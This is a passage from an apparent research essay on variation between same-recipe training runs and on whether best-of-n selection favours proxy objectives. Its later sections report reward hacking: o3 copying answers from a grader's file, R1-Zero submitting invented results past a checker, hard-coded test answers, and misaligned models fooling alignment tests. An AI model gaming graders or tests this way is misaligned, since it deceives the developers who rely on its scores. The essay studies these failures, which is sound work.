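As with the hypothetical ten CoinRun agents, these agents have equal scores and split evenly in what they pursue. But here one group looks for red and the other for green, so neither has learned what the designer wanted if that was a yellow line.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also looked for rare behaviour. They trained 512 agents to reach a white line and tested each on 11 pairs of other objects. Agent-439 was the only one that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly skilled. Finding something unusual isn't surprising, since they took 22 measurements per agent and were searching for oddities. But they tested each pair in 1,000 mazes, so the agent's preference is unlikely to be a fluke.

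With only one case in 512, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000. If the true rate is 1 in 512, a developer who trained ten agents would have about a 2% chance of getting one like it, and so would probably not know that the training recipe could produce it.

### Pre-training runs that fine-tune differently

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested how much a model's results after fine-tuning depend on its pre-training seed. They pre-trained a small language model 278 times on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The statements identified each city by a code and never gave its coordinates, so the model had to infer the map from them.

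They then fine-tuned every model on the new task of giving the angle between two lines, each joining two cities. In the training examples, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The test mixed cities from the two groups, which is easier for a model that represents all the cities on one map. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees.

The final pre-training losses fell within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Always giving the most common angle would have scored 0.10. Only 62 of the 278 runs beat 0.205, Yang and Park's threshold for saying that a model generalized at all, and only 15 reached 0.30, their threshold for a good run.

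Choosing runs with low pre-training loss would have been little better than chance at finding those 15. Of the 27 runs with the lowest loss, 2 (7%) were good, compared with 5% of all runs. Across the whole set, though, lower loss did go with somewhat better generalization (a correlation of −0.41).

A 5% difference in loss is large enough that it could reflect real differences in how well the models had trained. Yang and Park therefore fine-tuned 266 of the runs from the checkpoint where each first reached the same held-out loss, for half the usual time. Accuracy still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45. The runs that did well from these checkpoints mostly also did well from their final ones, with a correlation of 0.84.

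Scores on the original pre-training tasks didn't separate good runs from bad ones at any stage. After fine-tuning, the median run scored 0.89 on unmixed cities, and many runs that did well there failed on mixed ones. A simple readout of the models' internal activations identified more of the good runs than loss did, but it still missed about half.

The fine-tuning seed mattered less than the choice of pre-trained model. Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the pre-trained models 14 times each, and the choice of model accounted for about 90% of the variation in results. In a larger check with 43 randomly chosen models, it accounted for 74%. Models near the threshold could land on either side of it depending on the fine-tuning seed, but the others were consistently good or consistently bad.

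Reusing a good run's starting weights or data order doesn't help a developer get another good run, either. Yang and Park took ten runs and paired each one's starting weights with the data order of every other. The original run's score didn't predict how well its starting weights would do with another data order, or its data order with other starting weights. Only 2 of the 90 new combinations reached 0.30.

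### Safety scores and reasoning in Greek

Two experiments with larger language models give less clear results. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two open models on ordinary questions and answers containing nothing about safety. They used two datasets and five seeds for each, and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They measured harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that each model fulfilled.

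Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case, whatever the seed, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with one billion parameters fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests after four passes through one dataset, depending on the seed.

A nine-point gap could matter to a developer, but it is weak evidence that the seeds produced models with different dispositions. With 440 requests, the scores of five equally harmful models could easily span four or five points by chance. The nine-point gap is also the largest among 20 combinations of model, dataset and checkpoint. Chat systems usually generate text with some randomness, which adds further variation, and Fraser and colleagues got different scores when they tested the same fine-tuned model repeatedly. They were studying the reliability of safety tests, so they didn't check whether the runs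 scored equally on ordinary tasks.

In the other experiment, the ordinary score varied most. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe how their company, Sophea AI, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. They trained an Alibaba model with about 36 billion parameters three times, changing only the seed. Its accuracy on a Greek benchmark was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. All three runs reasoned almost entirely in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning ranged from 132 to 152 words across the runs.

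This 7.7-point gap was larger than any accuracy difference the team had previously attributed to better data or training methods. That is a reason for caution when selecting by score, though three runs can't establish how large the usual variation is. The stability of the language is weaker evidence of consistency than it sounds, because all three runs were already at the maximum. Reasoning length is better evidence because it had room to vary and changed little.

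Other behaviour did change with the seed. The benchmark required the answer on a final line in a set format, and the three runs failed to provide it on 10%, 41% and 3% of questions. The run that failed most often also had the lowest accuracy, so ranking by score would have correctly rejected it. The other two runs were 0.2 points apart in accuracy, but one missed the format about three times as often. A developer who cared about instruction-following would have needed to check it separately.

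### How much of the difference is noise?

A run that beats another on a test may be better, or it may have been lucky with the questions. Jordan (2023) separated these explanations in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* by training a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories.

The fully trained runs averaged 94.4% accuracy on the 10,000 test images, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs. Jordan split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points, so a developer who kept the top scorer would have gained almost nothing on new images.

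Jordan also derived an estimate of how much the runs really differ. Let $h$ be a trained model, $\mathrm{err}_S(h)$ its error rate on a test set of $n$ examples, and $\mathrm{err}_i(h)$ equal to 1 if it gets example $i$ wrong and 0 otherwise. With variances taken across training runs, the estimate is

$$\hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\mathrm{Var}_h\big(\mathrm{err}_S(h)\big) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Var}_h\big(\mathrm{err}_i(h)\big)\right).$$

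The first term in the brackets is the variation observed in the scores. The second is the variation expected if mistakes on different examples were independent, like separate coin flips. The difference is real variation in quality, which had a standard deviation of 0.033 points for CIFAR-10 and 0.034 for 1,000 runs on ImageNet.

The same reasoning can be applied to the BERT runs. Jordan proves that, for a test with $k$ possible answers and an average error rate $e$, the variance in scores is at least $e/(nk)$. The proof assumes that the runs are calibrated as a group, so that among images which 30% of runs label "cat", about 30% really are cats. MNLI has three possible answers, the held-out set has 9,815 pairs, and the runs were wrong about 16% of the time:

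$$\sqrt{\frac{0.16}{9815 \times 3}} \approx 0.0023.$$

That is a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The highest and lowest of 100 draws from a bell curve are typically about five standard deviations apart. Here that is 1.2 points, the range McCoy and colleagues observed. If the BERT runs meet Jordan's assumption, their MNLI scores may have differed only by luck. Keeping the top scorer would then have been the same as picking at random from runs whose accuracy on swapped sentences ranged from 0% to 66%.

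Jordan's result applies to new examples from the same source as the training data, so it doesn't show that seeds are unimportant on other data. When Jordan tested the ImageNet runs on images from different sources, the real differences between runs were much larger, for reasons Jordan doesn't know. On a set of sketches, the standard deviation was 0.257 points, more than seven times the figure for ordinary photographs.

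D'Amour and colleagues had found the same pattern with a different method. The ResNet-50 runs' scores on ordinary ImageNet varied about as much as they would if mistakes fell at random among the runs ($p = 0.20$), but their scores on ObjectNet varied more than that ($p = 0.002$). Both studies describe underspecified recipes.

The measured size of the problem depends heavily on the test. The standard deviation across runs is a quarter of a point on sketches, 2.4 points on pixelated images and 17 points on swapped sentences. Researchers who want to demonstrate variation tend to highlight the tests that show the most, so the largest figures don't describe what a developer should expect on a typical unfamiliar input.

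Jordan also found a case where the ordinary score was worth following. When the larger version of BERT is fine-tuned on a small dataset, some runs come out much worse than others. Across 1,000 runs, the observed standard deviation was 2.24 points, and Jordan estimated that real differences between runs had a standard deviation of 2.08. For the smaller version, the observed figure was 0.80 and the estimate was 0.21. Trying several seeds and keeping the best therefore makes sense for the larger model, but for the smaller one it mostly selects runs that scored well by luck.

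### The Pythia runs

The most reassuring evidence comes from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which studied 50 pre-training runs of Pythia, a family of open language models. The runs covered ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds and developed in similar ways during training, as did the models' internal representations of grammar and meaning.

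Only two runs, both at the largest size, stood out. Their training loss had jumped and their accuracy was also unusual, so a developer would have noticed them without any special test.

The runs agreed less on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. If $p_o$ is the share of questions on which they give the same answer and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, then

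$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

By the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. On questions with four equally common answers, this means two runs chose the same answer about 62% of the time, so runs with similar average scores still answered many questions differently. The runs had not necessarily learned different rules, since small models get many questions wrong and may guess differently.

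Yang and Park used 20 of these runs, ten with 160 million parameters and ten with 410 million. They fine-tuned each one on facts about invented people, such as which city a person lives in and which country the city is in. They then tested whether each model could name the country a person lives in when it had seen only the separate facts. The smaller models scored between 0.21 and 0.32, and the larger ones between 0.30 and 0.54.

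The result for the smaller models is weak. The test had one question about each of 160 people, so the best and worst of ten equally good models could easily score 11 points apart by chance. The spread among the larger models is about twice what chance would produce. Part of that spread may come from the two unusual runs, which were among the ten, or from the fine-tuning, since Yang and Park used only one fine-tuning seed for this comparison.

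The two studies' findings are compatible. Van der Wal and colleagues tested the models on standard benchmarks straight after pre-training and found them stable. Yang and Park trained the models further and tested them on combining facts in a way they hadn't been trained to. A developer who relied on the first study could reasonably treat the ten larger models as equivalent, and might then get quite different results from them after fine-tuning.

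### Larger models

All these models are far smaller than frontier models. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think an experiment like theirs would be infeasible at that scale, and Yang and Park say it is unknown whether their result holds for larger pre-training runs. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a suite of ten seven-billion-parameter pre-training runs, but its intermediate checkpoints aren't public. For post-training, there are the three Greek runs and the three 70-billion-parameter runs from Tülu 3. Neither set is large enough to reveal uncommon behaviour.

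The smaller experiments don't show a consistent trend with model size. BiT varied less than ResNet-50 on pixelated images but more on altered contrast. The larger BERT was less stable than the smaller one, and the larger Pythia models differed more after fine-tuning. Bigger models might still behave more alike as they learn from more varied data, because fewer shortcuts would fit all of it.

Frontier developers can seldom afford to repeat pre-training, so they would usually be choosing among post-training runs that share one pre-trained model. It therefore matters whether the differences between runs come from pre-training or post-training. In Yang and Park's experiment, most came from pre-training. But McCoy and colleagues' 100 runs all started from the same pre-trained weights and still differed by up to 66 points on swapped sentences. D'Amour and colleagues pre-trained a larger BERT with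 five different seeds, fine-tuned each version with 20, and found that changing the seed at either stage could change how much a model relied on gender stereotypes.

A developer can measure how differently same-scoring runs of a particular recipe behave by repeating the post-training and running the same stress tests on each resulting model. A few repeats would show whether behaviour varies widely, but would miss most rare problems. If one run in ten learned a proxy objective, three runs would include at least one such case only 27% of the time.

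## When does picking the top score favour a proxy objective?

Suppose one training run in ten learns a proxy objective, and the developer can't tell which. The developer trains $n$ runs with different seeds and keeps the one with the highest selection score (best-of-n selection). The chance of keeping a proxy run depends on how proxy runs score compared with the others.

If proxy runs always score higher, the developer avoids keeping one only when none of the $n$ runs learned the proxy, which has probability $0.9^n$. The chance of keeping a proxy run is therefore $1 - 0.9^n$, which rises with the number of runs, from 10% for one run to 65% for ten and 88% for twenty.

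If a run's score is unrelated to the objective it learned, the chance stays at 10% however many runs the developer trains. Picking the top score may still find a more skilled run.

If proxy runs always score lower, the developer keeps one only when every run learned the proxy, which has probability $0.1^n$. That is 1% for two runs and one in ten billion for ten.

These calculations treat the runs as independent, which is reasonable when they differ only in their seeds. They don't apply to checkpoints from a single run, which are likely to share an objective.

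### When the scores overlap

Scores seldom separate the two groups perfectly. Suppose that each group's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the average proxy run scores $\delta$ higher than the average intended run. Let $m$ be the midpoint between the two averages. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a run with score $s$ learned the proxy are

$$\frac{P(\text{proxy} \mid s)}{P(\text{intended} \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{proxy})}{P(\text{intended})} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{\delta\,(s-m)}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

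The exponential is the height of the proxy runs' bell curve at $s$ divided by the height of the other curve. A score at the midpoint leaves the odds unchanged, and each further point multiplies them by the same factor.

If $\delta = \sigma = 1$ and the winning score is two points above the midpoint, the factor is $e^2$, or about 7.4. The odds that this run learned the proxy rise from 1:9 to about 7.4:9, which raises the probability from 10% to about 45%.

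The number of runs doesn't appear in the formula, so once the developer knows the winning score, it makes no difference whether the winner was the best of five runs or of forty. But the best of forty will usually have a higher score, and so a higher chance of being a proxy run. Averaging over the scores the winner might get gives the following chances of keeping a proxy run.

| How proxy runs score | 1 run | 10 runs | 20 runs |
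|---|---|---|---|
| Always higher | 10% | 65% | 88% |
| One standard deviation higher on average | 10% | 29% | 36% |
| The same as the others | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| One standard deviation lower on average | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| Always lower | 10% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Small leads matter much less. In the earlier example with one distinguishing level in a thousand, the intended runs' lead was at most about a tenth of $\sigma$ on a 1,000-level test. Even a score two standard deviations above the midpoint would only lower the chance that the run learned the proxy from 10% to about 8%.

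A longer test reduces the part of $\sigma$ that comes from luck with the questions. This helps if intended runs have the higher average score. If proxy runs do, the longer test makes a proxy run more likely to score highest, so a developer who adds more questions of the same kind after a doubtful result could make the selection worse.

The formula also assumes that scores vary equally in both groups. If proxy runs have the same average as intended runs but a standard deviation 1.5 times as large, high scores still come disproportionately from proxy runs. A score 2.5 of the intended runs' standard deviations above the average would raise the chance of a proxy run from 10% to about 30%. A developer would therefore need to know how much each group's scores vary as well as which group scores higher on average. In practice, the developer knows neither of these, nor the initial 10% chance of a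 proxy run.

### Luck in the winning score

Even if objectives don't affect the scores at all, the winner's score is misleading, because the run that comes top has usually been lucky as well as good. Suppose that score and true quality are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, and measure each in standard deviations from its own average. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality of the winner}] = \rho \times \mathbb{E}[\text{score of the winner}].$$

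The highest of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With $\rho = 0.5$, the winner's true quality is on average only 0.77 standard deviations above the mean. The developer still does better than by picking a run at random, which would on average be at the mean, but gains less than the score suggests.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They were writing about business decisions, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the estimate for the chosen option will tend to be too high.

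Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a two-step proof. Let $v_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $\hat{v}_i$ its estimate. Let $a$ be the option with the highest estimate and $b$ the one that is truly best. Then

$$\hat{v}_a - v_a \;\ge\; \hat{v}_a - v_b \;\ge\; \hat{v}_b - v_b.$$

The left inequality holds because $b$ is truly at least as good as $a$, and the right one holds because $a$'s estimate is at least as high as $b$'s. Option $b$ is fixed before any estimates are made, so its error averages zero. The chosen option's error must therefore average zero or more. The proof doesn't require the errors to be normally distributed or independent.

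The size of the effect depends on how much the options' true values differ. The table shows results for three options with evenly spaced true values and estimation errors with a standard deviation of 1. The figures come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) because a fault in their original simulation understated the disappointment.

| Gap between neighbouring options | Average overestimate of the winner | Chance that the winner is truly best |
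|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Jordan's small image classifiers were close to the top row. Real differences between them explained little of the variation in their scores, so $\rho$ was only about 0.22. The best of ten such runs would appear to beat the average by 0.23 points but would really beat it by about 0.01. If Meta's 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena had all been equally good, the top one's rating would still have been about two standard errors too high.

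The post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes the curse as an over-optimistic estimate rather than a bad decision. The developer may be right to keep the top scorer but wrong about how good it is. Testing the winner again on new questions corrects the estimate. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) does this by choosing each checkpoint on a limited set of validation examples, then scoring it on separate test items.

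Luck in which questions a run gets doesn't favour proxy runs, because they are no more likely than other runs to get easy ones. It can hide a real lead held by runs that learned the intended objective, which makes the choice closer to random. A scoring error favours proxy runs when it depends on which objective a run learned. For example, a run that has learned to flatter its graders gains a little on every question. Testing it on new questions with the same graders won't remove that gain, so retesting would make the developer more confident in the wrong run.

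### When a few errors are very large

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the winner's expected quality can stop rising with its score when large errors are common enough. Under the bell-curve assumptions, expected quality keeps rising with the score, so a noisy score is always worth following.

They write the score as $V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is an independent error, and ask what happens to the expected quality of candidates whose score exceeds a threshold $t$ as $t$ rises. If the error has light tails, as a normal distribution does, and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality grows without limit. If the error has heavy tails, and much heavier ones than quality has, then

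$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V \mid V + X \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V].$$

Candidates with extremely high scores are then no better on average than candidates picked at random.

A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values often enough that an extreme total usually comes from just one of them. If two people have a combined height of 4.2 metres, both are probably tall, but if they have a combined fortune of ten billion dollars, one of them probably has nearly all of it. If a score is the sum of a run's quality, which is distributed like height, and an error, which is distributed like wealth, then an extreme score is probably nearly all error.

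A test score that stops at 100% can't have heavy tails in the strict sense, but a loophole can have much the same effect. Suppose the score normally measures quality perfectly, but one run in a hundred finds a bug that gives it full marks whatever its quality. The top scorer among ten runs would on average be about 1.4 standard deviations better than a random run. Among a hundred runs, this advantage falls to 0.9, because there is a 63% chance that at least one run found the bug. With 300 runs it is about 0.1, so the developer would have done better to train fewer.

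To see how large the errors are in practice, Kwa and colleagues ran two open reward models on tens of thousands of texts, some made of random tokens and some written by a chat model. The rewards mostly looked normally distributed, though one model's results on random text were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token strings that would earn unusually high rewards, and found only modest gains.

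That is mildly reassuring about reward models, although light-tailed rewards suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues also say that the independence assumption seems to fail in practice. If the error depends on quality, or on what the model has learned, their light-tailed result no longer guarantees that selecting for high scores will help.

### Picking the best of many answers

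Researchers have measured best-of-$n$ selection most carefully for answers, where a single model writes $n$ answers to a question and the one that a reward model scores highest is kept. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human raters, because measuring the true quality of the chosen answers would have taken an enormous number of human ratings. They treated the large model's scores as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models on labels from the large model, used the smaller models to select answers, and scored the selected answers with the large model.

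They needed a measure of how strongly selection had acted, and used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the distribution of selected answers with that of ordinary ones. For best-of-n selection it depends only on $n$. Let $u$ be the share of ordinary answers that a given answer outscores. For a random answer, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$, its density is $n u^{n-1}$, so the divergence is

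$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This comes to 1.4 for ten answers, 5.9 for a thousand and 10 for 60,000. Writing $d$ for the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the true gain in quality followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model's size and training data. They chose this formula from experiments with up to a thousand answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

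The gain rises to a peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. Most of the gain comes early. If the peak were at a thousand answers, picking the best of ten would achieve 74% of the maximum gain. At 60,000 answers, the gain would have fallen to 91% of the maximum.

Gao and colleagues think true quality falls mainly because very high-scoring answers are unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were better throughout its training data, for instance, it may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, which fits this explanation. Random noise that follows a bell curve can't explain the fall, because true quality would then always rise with the score.

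The experiment leaves out human raters' mistakes, which matter for choosing among runs. It treats the large reward model as correct by definition, so the results include only the smaller models' failures to imitate it. When human raters are fooled, an answer can do well on both measurements and still be bad.

Gao and colleagues found no equally neat rule for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September 2026, supply one. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons between answers that the developer has collected, $K$ the largest divergence that selection may use, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of true quality, and $p$ the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. If quality is normally distributed, they prove that

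$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The average quality of the best of $N$ normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean, and $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ different answers. The comparisons provide no information about the rest, so no method can do better than finding the best relevant answer among those $2M$. The divergence limit gives the other half of the bound. Aouad and colleagues also show that a well-designed set of comparisons can come within a constant factor of this bound.

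The practical advice is to select more strongly only as the amount of data grows. Raising $K$ far beyond $\log(pM)$ can't raise the limit and risks the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. More data helps slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the data half of the rule over that range. They treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and used three smaller ones to make the selections. For the smallest, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$ and 80% for $\sqrt{M}$. When they added noise that changed about a third of the comparison labels, $\log M$ fitted the smallest model slightly better. The experiment clearly rules out fast growth with data, but it is less decisive about whether the gain follows $\sqrt{\log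 M}$ or $\log M$.

### From answers to runs

Both papers study selection among one model's answers, not among training runs. Aouad and colleagues leave even training a model against the reward to future work. Some of the mathematics in these papers also applies to choosing among runs, but the measured constants almost certainly don't.

The divergence formula requires only $n$ independent candidates and no ties, so it also applies to training runs. Choosing the best of ten runs gives a divergence of 1.4, and choosing the best of a hundred gives 3.6. Both are far below the 10 that Gao and colleagues reached, and few developers could afford enough full runs to get near 10.

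The small number of runs also limits how much selection can favour a rare kind of model. If a share $q$ of runs has some property, the best of $n$ runs has it with probability at most $1-(1-q)^n$, which never exceeds $nq$. If one run in 10,000 learns a proxy, picking the best of ten runs would select such a run at most 0.1% of the time, even if it always scored highest. An exploit equally rare among answers would almost certainly appear at least once in 60,000 candidate answers.

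Runs also differ from answers in how errors accumulate. A run's score is an average over perhaps a thousand questions, which shrinks independent errors by a factor of about 32 and makes run scores less vulnerable to the heavy-tailed flukes in Kwa and colleagues' theorem. But averaging doesn't remove an error that raises the score on every question, and a learned proxy objective is likely to produce that kind of error.

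The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how one reward model's mistakes relate to the answers one model tends to write. There is no reason to expect the same values when choosing among runs, which may differ only slightly or may use completely different strategies. These experiments don't show whether true quality would peak at five runs, at 5,000, or not at all.

Training also applies much more optimization pressure than choosing among ten finished runs. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves a model much further from its starting point than best-of-n selection does. If the reward has an easy loophole, training may lead nearly every run to exploit it before the developer compares any scores. Selection can then do little harm, because few good runs are left to reject.

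### Do models that cheat score higher?

To find out which case holds in practice, researchers would need many runs of one recipe, each with a selection score and a separate measure of the objective. The available experiments compare different models or stages of training, and they mostly measure reward hacking rather than goal misgeneralization.

A model that uses a known loophole in the score can outscore models that don't. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trained models on mathematics and coding tasks with loopholes, such as a hint in the question that gave away the answer, until they earned more reward than models trained without loopholes, and only then counted them as "hacking models". Their higher reward is therefore part of the definition and can't be used to estimate how often a hacking run would win among ordinary runs.

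*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives less circular evidence from simple grid-based games adapted for language models. Training on the visible reward reliably raised it, but a hidden measure of safety didn't improve and sometimes got worse. A developer who ranked checkpoints by the visible reward would tend to pick later ones without getting a safer model.

A similar problem arises when code is scored by how many visible tests it passes, because solutions that exploit the tests, for instance by writing the expected answers into the program, get full credit. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), between 5% and 40% of the solutions that passed the visible tests on a standard coding benchmark showed signs of such exploitation. For one model, Qwen3-8B, the rate of this behaviour rose from 3% after training on examples to 17% after reinforcement learning.

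How often a model hacks can also change quickly within one run. *SimHack* (2026), which uses a few earlier runs to predict when hacking will begin, notes that reinforcement learning can discover a rare hack and rapidly amplify it. In its coding experiments, runs with more hacking at the start didn't necessarily become dominated by it sooner. If hacking raises the reward, the top-scoring checkpoint will probably come from after hacking became common, unless the developer stops the run early.

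The most detailed comparison of finished models is Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026). It tests 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on long tasks with files and software tools, such as searching logs or building a small prediction model. Each task can be done honestly but also has shortcuts. In one log-search task, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 found a file meant for the grading program and copied the answers from it. This took two steps, while the honest method takes about eight.

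The clearest contrast is between two DeepSeek models built on the same pre-trained base. DeepSeek-V3, whose post-training relied mainly on example answers, used exploits 0.6% of the time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, used them 13.9% of the time. The difference was similar in all four groups of tasks. Thaman calls this an observational comparison because the models' post-training also differed in other ways.

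R1-Zero also completed more tasks, 81.2% against 77.8%. A developer choosing between the two by success rate would have kept the one that cheated more. But a 3.4-point gap could easily be chance at the benchmark's sample sizes, and the other models don't show a clear pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate, 88.5%, with no exploits detected on the standard tasks. OpenAI's o3 came second at 87.9%, with exploits 11.8% of the time. The correlation between success rate and exploit rate across all 13 models is about 0.26, which is compatible with no relationship given so few models.

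Thaman also closed many of the loopholes, for example by hiding the grader's files and checking each step. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%. Cheating therefore seems to have added almost nothing to the success rate, which should have dropped further if the models had needed exploits to pass many of the tasks.

That result depends on how the benchmark measures success. The grader recalculates the answers using hidden data, so some exploits get no credit. In one task, R1-Zero read the submission checker's code, found that it never opened the trained model, and submitted invented results with an empty model file. The submission passed the visible checks, and only the hidden recalculation exposed it. A developer who selected models by the visible checker's score would have counted it as a success. Thaman doesn't report how the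 models would have ranked on that checker, so we can't tell whether the ones that cheat would have ranked first.

The advantage might also be larger on harder tasks. When Thaman made the tasks harder but kept the same shortcuts, R1-Zero's exploit rate rose to 22.3%. Claude Opus 4.5's rose from zero to 1.2%, though that change is too small to be reliable by itself. Honest solutions took a median of 23 steps on the harder tasks, compared with 12 on the standard ones. Under a tight time limit, or a score that rewards speed, a run that takes shortcuts would therefore gain most on the tasks where honest runs are most likely to fail.

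## Is rejecting runs with an alignment test safer than training against it?

A developer who worries that high scores come from cheating can add an alignment test, an evaluation meant to show whether a model pursues the intended objective. The developer can run the test only after training and discard any run that fails, or make the result part of the reward, so that training pushes the model towards passing. Both methods yield a model that passes, but passing may be much weaker evidence of alignment if the model was trained to pass.

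### The argument for holding the test back

Call a run aligned if its model pursues the intended objective. Suppose a developer has a long list of training recipes, and 10% of the runs they produce are aligned. Aligned runs pass the test 90% of the time, and misaligned runs pass 10% of the time. Out of 100 runs, 10 are aligned and 9 of those pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and 9 of those pass too. So half of the passing runs are aligned:

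$$P(\text{aligned}\mid\text{pass}) = \frac{0.1\times 0.9}{0.1\times 0.9 + 0.9\times 0.1} = 50\%.$$

A developer who tries recipes at random and keeps the first run that passes will get an aligned model 50% of the time, compared with 10% without the test.

Now suppose the test is easy to fool, so that any misaligned model that fails would pass after a small change to its weights, while remaining misaligned. If training penalizes failure, it will probably make that small change before it replaces the model's objective. Nearly every run will then pass, and a passing run will still have about a 10% chance of being aligned.

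Rejecting runs only selects among models trained without using the test, whereas training against the test can produce a model that fools it, which ordinary training would almost never do. The 50% follows arithmetically from the assumptions, but the 10% is a prediction about how training would behave and could be wrong.

Rejection takes more compute because only 18% of runs pass, so the developer needs about 5.6 runs on average to get one that passes. One round of supervised fine-tuning took 3,200 GPU-hours for the 70B Tülu 3 model, so 5.6 rounds would take about 18,000. A developer with enough compute for only three runs has a 45% chance that at least one will pass. If none does, the developer will be under pressure to release one anyway, and a run that failed has only about a 1% chance of being aligned.

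The example also assumes a good test and a fairly high base rate. If only 1% of runs are aligned, and aligned runs are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, passing raises the odds that a run is aligned from 1:99 to 2:99. That is about a 2% chance, which is too low to justify releasing the run.

Adding a second test would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. With the original numbers, the developer would need about 11 runs to get one that passed both tests, and 90% of the runs that passed would be aligned. If the same misaligned models pass both tests, the second adds very little.

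### When one failure predicts the next

The 50% figure also assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently. But one developer's recipes share things like the pre-trained model, much of the data, and the developer's ideas about what should work. If one recipe fails, the others may well fail for the same reason.

In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all the recipes produce aligned models and a 90% chance that none do. The developer retrains until a run passes. If the first run passes, the two possibilities are equally likely, because $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.9 \times 0.1$. If the first run fails and the second passes, the probabilities are

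$$\underbrace{0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}_{\text{all aligned}} = 0.009 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}_{\text{none aligned}} = 0.081,$$

so the passing run is aligned with probability $0.009/0.090$, or 10%. Each further failure divides the odds by nine. A pass on the third attempt gives odds of 1:81, or about 1%.

Averaged over all the attempts on which the first pass might come, the chance is 10%, the same as before any testing. If the developer keeps retraining, some run will eventually pass whether or not the recipes work, so an eventual pass is no evidence either way.

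The truth is probably somewhere between this case and full independence. The middle row of the table assumes a 20% chance that half of all runs are aligned and an 80% chance that none are, so any given run again has a 10% chance of being aligned.

| How the runs are related | Aligned, if run 1 passes | If run 2 is the first to pass | If run 3 is the first to pass | Average when retraining until a pass |
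|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each has its own 10% chance | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Half are aligned, or none | 50% | 37% | 25% | 18% |
| All are aligned, or none | 50% | 10% | 1% | 10% |

A pass on the first attempt is equally strong evidence of alignment in every row. Under the middle row's assumptions, a model that passed after nine others had failed would have about a 0.6% chance of being aligned. This is another reason for developers to disclose how many runs they rejected.

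The CoinRun agents moved right whatever the seed, so retraining them with new seeds would have been close to the bottom row. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents differed from seed to seed, so another seed could have helped. After a failure, switching to a substantially different recipe should generally help more than changing the seed. It also makes sense to decide beforehand how many failures to accept before concluding that the whole approach doesn't work.

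### Could training on the test still be better?

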